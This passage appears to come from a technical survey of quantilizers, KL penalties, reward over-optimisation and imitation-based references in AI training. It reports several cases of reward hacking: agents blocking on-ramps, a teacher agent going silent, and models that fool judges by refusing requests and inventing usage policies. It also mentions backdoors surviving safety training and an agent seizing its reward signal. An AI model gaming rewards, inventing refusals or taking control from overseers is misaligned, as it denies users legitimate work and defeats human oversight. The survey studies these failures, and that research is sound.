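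Disasters can also require skill. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it would struggle to write a change that the company accepted, let alone cause serious harm. Random behaviour is a very safe distribution in this case, but a quantilizer based on it would almost never find useful code. A more skilled distribution makes good actions more common, but may make disasters more common too. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that asking a language model for the actions of very capable agents means sampling from a riskier class of actions, and makes it more likely that some come from an imitation of a deceptive agent.

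Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, restricting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results, but a designer would still have to find that amount. Choosing q poses the same problem. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing agents from exploiting flawed rewards over many steps, lists the difficulty of judging what is "good enough" as the shortcoming of quantilizers.

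Selection is also an inefficient way to gain ability. A q of 0.01 takes about 100 samples per action and provides less than 7 bits of selection. Twenty bits would take about a million samples and raise the upper limit on the risk of disaster by the same factor. The forum post concludes that training a larger model for longer is probably more competitive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also expects a significant loss of performance, because the method restricts an agent's planning everywhere, even where the proxy reward is correct. This is a strong objection to using quantilizers for every task, but a weaker one for tasks that people already do well some of the time and where a mistake would do great harm.

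Even then, someone has to establish that r is low. For a figure of one in a million, 1,000 administrators would need more than eight years to record the three million days without a deletion between them. A learned model of human behaviour may also leave the quantilizer little choice. If the model correctly predicts that a particular administrator will do the same thing 99.99% of the time, that one action may make up nearly all of the top 1%.

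### Experiments with flawed rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Its quantilizer visits every state, lists those where the observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. The trusted distribution is uniform over all states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common enough for at least 3% of states to meet this threshold. At most about 3% of the listed states are then corrupt, and the agent's average loss is at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward can have a loss close to 1.

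The guarantee depends on the agent drawing a state at random rather than a policy. Thousands of policies may lead to the same corrupt state, so a random draw among the highest-scoring policies could end there almost every time. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general agent that chooses among policies that earn their reward in different states, but they consider it impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

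They tested the simple version in a gridworld of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while goal squares had a true reward of 0.9 and other squares 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step. Its last column is calculated from the rule and shows what an agent would earn by staying on a square chosen uniformly at random from the goal squares and the corrupt one.

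| Goal squares | Ordinary learning agent | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers did far better than the ordinary agent when there were several goal squares. With only one goal square, even a perfect quantilizer has a 50% chance of settling on the corrupt square. All three thresholds allow the same squares, so the large differences in the top row suggest that the trained agents followed the rule only loosely.

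Carey used human demonstrations as the trusted distribution in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that can lead to a particular mistake. In the first, a car has to reach a finish line but earns reward for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards but earns reward for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer does not want. Carey ranked whole recorded episodes by the proxy reward and trained neural networks to imitate the best ones.

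Agents trained to maximise the proxy reward made the expected mistakes, and the quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. However, the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings only in the hopping robot task, and only with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, although pinball was the only one where the cost bound applied in theory. One likely reason is a shortage of data. Carey had 380 pinball games, so the top 1% is about four games. The networks also only approximate the top fraction, and the bound does not cover their errors. The results support the claim that quantilizers game rewards less than maximisers do, but they give little evidence that selecting the top fraction adds much to imitation.

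### Long plans and many agents

An agent usually makes many decisions, and the factor of 1/q can apply to each. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular choices in a row, and people make all 20 once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of the actions at every step can double the probability of each choice. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, it has no guarantee against this disaster. If each decision instead causes harm separately, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times its value under the trusted distribution.

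If a quantilizer ranks whole plans instead of single actions, the factor applies only once, but selection improves the results less. For example, if people get each of 100 independent choices right half the time, an agent that picks from the better half every time gets all 100 right, with a permitted factor of 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole sequence. An agent that picks from the top 1% of complete plans gets about 63 right, with a permitted factor of 100. This tradeoff may help explain Taylor's finding, as MIRI reports it, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

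Ranking plans also requires predicting their results before anyone carries them out. A language model can write 100 complete answers and discard all but one, but an agent cannot take back emails it has already sent.

A mathematical extension of quantilizers deals with sequences of decisions when the hidden cost depends only on which states the agent visits. Let Z_R(s) be the share of time that the trusted policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z_M(s) be the same for the agent. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

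Σ Z_M(s) · r(s) − η · max_s [ Z_M(s) / Z_R(s) ]

where r(s) is now the proxy reward in state s and η is the weight on the hidden cost. The ratio is the largest factor by which the agent could raise that cost. It compares time spent in each state, so it does not automatically multiply with every decision on the way there. If the world has finitely many states and known rules, an algorithm can find a suitable policy in polynomial time, and that policy needs to take only the current state into account.

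The states must include everything that affects the cost. If harm comes from selling shares on 20 days in a row, each state has to record the last 20 days of sales. The designer then needs some idea of which histories could be dangerous, and the original bound did not require this.

Several agents can also cause a disaster together that none could cause alone. Suppose each of 1,000 traders sells everything on 1% of days, independently of the others. They will practically never all sell on the same day. If 1,000 copies of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 replace them, and the proxy reward ranks selling highest, all the copies sell at once and the market may crash. Each copy makes selling at most 100 times as likely as it was for the trader it replaced, but the bound for the whole group is a factor of 100¹⁰⁰⁰.

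Some human habits are tolerable only because they are rare. Suppose the administrators skip their backup test on 1% of days, which does little harm because they will probably run it the next day. Testing takes up disk space, so the 1% of days with the most free space could all be days without a test. A quantilizer that picks from these days would never test the backups. It would skip the test 100 times as often as the administrators do, which the bound permits, but a fault in the backups could go unnoticed for months. Ranking whole months of work instead of single days would help, since the administrators almost never go a month without a test.

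## KL-regularised fine-tuning and the starting model

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so every answer requires generating n samples. Developers can avoid this by training the model to give high-scoring answers directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to maximise this proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

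### The objective and its solution

Let π₀(x) be the probability of output x under the reference policy, π(x) its probability under the model in training, and r(x) its proxy reward. Training maximises

E_π[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Each nat of KL divergence costs β points of reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

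π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one step. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β · ln( Z · π*(x)/π₀(x) ). Putting this into the objective turns it, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows, into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

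Suppose a model has three possible outputs. One of them is very rare and exploits a flaw in the reward model, which gives it 10 points:

| Output | Reward | Probability under the reference | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0 | 90% | 83.4% | 26.7% |
| Better answer | 1 | 9.99% | 15.3% | 8.0% |
| Flawed answer | 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 65.3% |

Halving β makes the flawed answer 47 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the reference rises from 0.07 to 5.4 nats. At β = 1, the better answer is less common than before training.

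The penalty keeps a bad output rare only if the reference rarely produces it and the reward model does not overrate it by much. An output that is ten times rarer than another under the reference needs 2.3β more reward to become equally common under the best policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, no output can be more than e^(10/β) times as likely under the best policy as under the reference. At β = 1 this is a max-divergence limit of 10 nats, which protects against rare events much better than a KL limit of the same size. At β = 0.1 the factor is e^100, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

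The objective does not make the reference safe. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) penalise a learning agent for departing from a policy that they assume stays within a set of safe states. They point out that similar constraints in other work do not imply safety, because the reference behaviour may include unsafe states. They also acknowledge that their assumption may be hard to satisfy in some environments.

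### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence for output x, and π* is the posterior. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The probability of a text with a 1% chance of being inoffensive, relative to that of a certainly inoffensive text, is 100 times lower under π* than under the reference model.

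On this reading, developers would want a penalty even if the reward were perfect, because it preserves the variety of the original model's text. Without it, the policy that maximises reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text and produces nothing else. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments on translation, summarisation and story generation in which maximising reward alone made texts less fluent and less varied.

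When the reward is a log probability, the update is also fairly safe. Such a reward cannot exceed zero, so at β = 1 no text becomes more than 1/Z times as likely, where Z is the probability that a text from the reference is inoffensive. A quantilizer with q = Z has the same limit. But a reward model's scores usually aren't log probabilities. In the example with three outputs, a reward of 10 at β = 1 counts as evidence 22,026 times stronger than a reward of 0, although nobody had grounds for that much confidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing experimental settings, and β is one of these.

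### How far a model can move before it gets worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a model moves away from its starting point. Because human judgements are expensive, a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the data for smaller proxy reward models, and Gao and colleagues then trained language models to maximise the proxies' scores. With enough optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which they called over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

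d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL(π‖π₀)

and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. By this formula, the gold score peaks at some divergence and is back at its starting level at about 7.4 times that divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

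Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the law as a variable. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n sampling and for policies of the exponential form above. A developer could use such a law to choose a KL budget, but would first have to collect gold scores, and a gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

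Only weak evidence suggests that the KL penalty does more than limit how far the model moves from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a chosen KL divergence.

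### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks whether a small KL divergence guarantees a good result when the reward is wrong. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

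To construct such a policy, take every output whose reward exceeds t and scale up their probabilities until they total c/t. These outputs earn more than t points each, so they add at least about c points to the average. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare they were. The next table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t):

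| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, both thresholds raise the average reward by about 15 points, and the higher one does so with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. With the light tail, a gain of about 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold is. Heavy tails also make the normalising constant Z infinite, so the penalised objective has no best policy and the result depends on how training proceeds.

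A policy with almost zero KL divergence from the reference behaves almost exactly like it. If the true utility is light-tailed, the policy's average utility is therefore also close to the reference's, and the "catastrophe" is that an enormous gain in reward brings no real improvement in utility. That outcome is mild if the reference was safe. However, a rare disaster with an enormous loss would violate the light-tail assumption.

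For light-tailed errors that are independent of the true utility, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result. If utility has no upper limit, it grows indefinitely as β approaches zero. Independence is essential. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on outputs whose utility is between −1 and 1. The very highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre outputs with large errors. As selection gets stricter, average utility settles at 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

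"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely finds extreme cases, the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 1.9 points above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

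This is fairly good evidence that the theorem does not describe these two models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences. Over-optimisation then needs another explanation, because light tails and independence together would have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility depend on each other, because outputs that a reward model badly overrates may also have features that people dislike. They also expect heavy tails in other kinds of reward, such as the profits of an agent that trades shares. Capping those profits would teach the agent to ignore huge losses.

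### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

People often describe reward hacking as scoring well on the proxy and badly on the real goal, but this leaves open what counts as a proxy and what counts as badly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, settle both with a reference policy, which they call the base policy:

- A reward is a **correlated proxy** if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero, across the states and actions that the base policy visits.
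- **Reward hacking** occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy optimised for speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

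The definition matches common usage well when the base policy is acceptable. But if the base policy is a language model that often misleads people, then by this definition an optimised model that misleads them just as often has not hacked its reward, regardless of its score.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

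G ≥ (1/r) · ( G̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the average, under the new policy, of the factor by which each state and action has become more likely, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25 and rules out nothing of interest.

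The objective that follows from the bound is the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Keeping the base policy makes the bound zero, so the best policy under this objective cannot be worse than the base policy. However, the right multiple depends on the correlation r, which designers have to estimate without full knowledge of the true reward. A low r also makes improvement hard to guarantee, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ² and, at r = 0.3, has to reach 95% of that maximum before the bound becomes positive.

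Chi-squared divergence averages the factor itself, while KL divergence averages only its logarithm. In the example with three outputs, lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the KL divergence from 0.07 to 5.4 and χ² from 1.9 to about 4,260. A limit on χ² therefore does more to keep rare outputs rare. If the reference produces a disaster with probability p, the new policy's probability is at most about p + √(p · χ²). With p at one in a million and χ² at 100, this bound is about 1%.

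Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence over the states an agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so its distribution of actions was similar, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing both states and actions for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

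The experiments covered five tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
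| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. Comparing states made a large difference in the glucose task, where a penalty on actions alone brought no improvement. Replacing KL with χ² usually helped less. For the chatbot, the switch raised the score from 16.81 to 16.94, which is within the variation between runs. Each figure comes from the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who knows only the proxy could not have picked. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

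### What developers do now

In RLHF, the frozen starting model is still the usual reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls this the de facto standard and names InstructGPT and Claude as examples. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for scientific peer review, uses a frozen reference and a β of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

Many developers who train models to reason have dropped the penalty. Their reward usually comes from a rule, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe, removes the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also left it out for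 rule-based rewards, and adds that the penalty slows training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the model and its reference could not both fit in the memory of the developers' two processors.

Some training of this kind still uses the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies it to every token, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it to stabilise training and limit the effect of spurious rewards.

Recipes without the KL penalty usually still clip each update, which limits how much the update can change the probability of a token. But this change is measured relative to the version of the model that produced the latest samples. That version is itself updated during training, so clipping does not limit how far the model can drift over a whole training run.

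A rule that checks answers makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, so there is less over-optimisation to prevent, but the rule checks only the answer. Keeping a model close to a reference also restrains behaviour that nobody thought to measure, and a developer who drops the penalty loses that restraint. DAPO's argument shows that the restraint would hinder a reasoning model, but not that the model doesn't need it.

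The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when another language model judges the answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, the gold judge's scores eventually fell while the smaller judges' scores kept rising. Scores ran only from 0 to 9, so heavy tails cannot have been the cause.

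With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores stayed high because the trained models had learned to fool the gold judge too. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

These models had no KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues had found that it did not improve performance. The formula for π* suggests a possible reason. Their training algorithm, GRPO, measures rewards in standard deviations within a group of answers to the same prompt. At a weight of 0.1, the value in *ReviewGuard*, one standard deviation of reward offsets roughly 10 nats of divergence, so the penalty restrains the model only weakly. A much larger weight might prevent the hacking, but the model would also learn much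 less.

### Moving the reference during training

Some developers keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference with the current model. One version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained from a model with 32 billion parameters, used a β of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the objective and the model stops improving.

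If training reaches the best policy before each reset, every round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r(x)/β). As Ackermann and colleagues also show, k rounds therefore produce the same model as a single round with β/k. In the example with three outputs at β = 2, the flawed answer's probability is 1.4% after one round, 65% after two and 99.6% after three. The stepwise inaction baseline, which also moves with the agent, has the same weakness.

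In practice, Ackermann and colleagues got a higher true reward with resets than this equivalence predicts. They attribute this to training settling in flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely alter the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. They propose penalising steep gradients directly, with no reference policy. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and stopped a small model from exploiting its judge on school mathematics. However, their theory allows for flat regions where the reward is wrong, and the method does not limit how far the model moves.

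### An aligned model as the reference

The safety case for a KL penalty is stronger when the starting model is already well behaved and the new training data might make it behave worse. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. This effect worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look harmless.

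Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on four such datasets, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. They presumed the original to be aligned, and it gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of general questions. After fine-tuning, the shares of misaligned answers were:

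| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Questions on the trained topic, no penalty | Questions on the trained topic, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

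The penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment. Each figure comes from a single run scored by another language model, but the pattern is the same for all four datasets and in a larger model.

The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. In one task, the model had to simplify algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the swapped versions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty reached 0% to 1%. The penalty suppresses unusual conventions as well as harmful habits, since both are improbable under the original model. It had little effect on accuracy in more realistic tasks. Accuracy on questions in Faroese rose slightly, from 41.6% to 44.6%, and reinforcement learning on school mathematics reached 87.7% instead of 90.7%.

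Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing carefully chosen examples of good behaviour into the training data, which reduced general misalignment by about 94% and still let the model learn the swapped operators. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that the protection a KL penalty gives is fragile, because a little further training without the penalty brings the general misalignment back. The bilingual model that had learned to imitate an English-only one recovered its Korean just as easily.

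### A reference that already has the trait

Developers often use RLHF to remove faults from the same model that serves as the reference for the KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model with good and bad outputs. The penalty moves the log-odds of a bad output toward their value under the reference, at a speed proportional to the gap. It therefore improves a model that has become worse than the reference, but also worsens one that has become better.

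Suppose the reference flatters its users in 30% of replies. The solution of the penalised objective gives the share of flattering replies after training, if the reward depends only on whether a reply flatters:

| Effect of flattery on the reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs one point | 13.6% | 0.002% |
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Earns one point | 53.8% | 99.99% |

If the reward model gives flattery low scores, a strong KL penalty preserves much of the starting model's flattery, and the developer would do better with a weak one. If it gives flattery high scores, as it may well do when trained on people's preferences, a strong penalty limits the increase. The model still flatters more than before, and a transfer bound is of little help, because multiplying a starting rate of 30% by 3.4 gives more than 100%. If the reward doesn't depend on flattery, the model flatters as much as before,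 whatever the value of β.

The same penalty therefore has different uses at different stages. When a developer first trains a model to be harmless, the reference is a model that nobody yet trusts to be harmless. The penalty preserves its fluency and variety, and any gain in safety must come from the reward. Later, when somebody fine-tunes the finished model for a new purpose, the penalty can help preserve that safety. Resetting the reference can undo this advantage if the model has started to exploit its reward, because that model then becomes the reference for the next round.

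Training computes the reward and the penalty only on the prompts it uses, so both may miss a trait that appears only in response to unusual prompts. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, survived safety training. If the reference model has a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training, the fine-tuned model can keep the backdoor even when its measured divergence from the reference is zero.

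## When the reference is a learned imitation of a trusted policy

Keeping an agent's behavior close to that of trusted people requires knowing how likely those people are to take each action. Nobody can calculate that, so developers use an imitator, which is a model trained to predict what people do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still do things that the trusted people would never do.

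### Close to the model, far from the people

Training on records of people's actions makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖imitator) small. The designers want KL(agent‖people) to be small too, but the first two being small does not guarantee this, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that rule means that two towns each within 10 miles of a third are within 20 miles of each other.

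Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose the people's coin always lands tails, while the imitator gives heads a probability of 0.5%. KL(people‖imitator) is about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent sometimes produces heads and the people never do.

An agent with a reason to produce heads can do so far more often than the imitator. If heads stands for deleting a company's backups, an agent that is certain to delete them has a KL divergence of ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the imitator. More data increases this divergence, but slowly. Under a standard rule of Bayesian estimation, an imitator trained on n days without a deletion assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a deletion on the next day. After a million such days, the divergence for an agent certain to delete the backups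 is still only 13.8 nats.

### What a careful predictor cannot rule out

In the coin example, the imitator has seen the same situation many times, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns new situations, where the records contain no direct evidence about what people would do. The imitator in the theorem is Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced the people's actions. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. The predictor multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to the actions people took, then uses the resulting weights to average the programs' predictions.

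The theorem measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

Suppose the records of a group of administrators end in December 2029, when an agent rewarded for free disk space takes over. The start of 2030 is an event that has never happened before. The proof then goes as follows:

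1. Take any program that predicts the administrators. Add an instruction to do whatever frees the most disk space from 2030 onward. This makes the program Δ bits longer.
2. The altered program starts with a weight 2^Δ times smaller than the original's.
3. The two programs make identical predictions until 2030, so no earlier record can change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true of every other program. When 2030 begins, the altered programs together therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
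5. The imitator must then give any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a reward-maximising agent would give it.

The log ratio between the reward-maximiser and the imitator is therefore never more than Δ bits, and neither is its average:

KL(maximiser‖imitator) ≤ K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d

E is the new event and U is the proxy reward. The number u is the threshold the program uses to decide that a plan is good enough, and d is a constant for the code that searches through plans. All four can have short descriptions. Adding up rewards takes very little code, and so does trying every possible plan. Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, so the code counts as short even if no computer could finish the search. The number u depends on the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history, but the number of bits needed to write u to a fixed precision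 grows only logarithmically with the history's length.

The formula does not include what the administrators would really do in 2030. The imitator alone would hardly ever follow the altered programs, because their share of the weight can be tiny, but an agent that maximises reward has a reason to seek them out. The agent can also imitate people until the new event and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

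If Δ is 200 bits, the switch adds at most 139 nats of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life. A limit that averages 0.1 nats per action permits that much after 1,390 actions. A smaller total limit does not rule out the switch either, because KL divergence is an average. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2^(−200), an agent with a total KL limit of 10 nats can still make it with a probability of about 7%. A max-divergence limit of 10 nats would keep that probability below 10^(−55), but it too would stop preventing the switch once it reached Δ.

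The theorem shows that a policy can obtain a very high proxy reward with only a small KL divergence from the reference. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the policy does to get that reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if a KL penalty fails with that kind of predictor, better training of ordinary models may not fix the problem.

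### Why more data helps slowly

If the designers collect records until the end of 2040, the start of 2041 is new instead of the start of 2030. Reaching step T is always a new event, and describing it takes little more than log₂ T bits, which is about 20 bits for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. Collecting a million times as much data therefore adds only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the length of this description.

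Cohen and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, over time, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. This is because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. That event may come long after the agent stops operating, so the estimate from the step number is more useful in practice. They also compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

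### Total variation and a perfect reference

Total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL divergence, even if the designers knew exactly how likely people were to take each action. Moving a percentage point of probability adds the same amount to this distance wherever the agent moves it, including to an action that people never take. The agent therefore moves as much probability as the limit allows to whichever action earns the most proxy reward.

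Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions optimal for the proxy reward become more likely, and their theorem also covers long sequences of actions. A KL limit relative to the people being imitated would at least forbid whatever those people never do. Cohen and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to using the imitator as the reference, and they still prefer KL divergence for measuring closeness.

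### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether language models have a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and also served as the agent's reference. Another model scored how positive the sentiment of each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

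They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it stopped constraining the agent once the agent found a high-reward strategy. With a stronger penalty, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a network that cannot exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points. Short turns also leave room for more replies, and so more rewards. The agents used much of their budget at the start to establish the pattern of silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents also used part of the budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. The 10-nat agents' budget was too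 small for the change in spacing, and they kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and picked the better teacher and the more complex or unpredictable one:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
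| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

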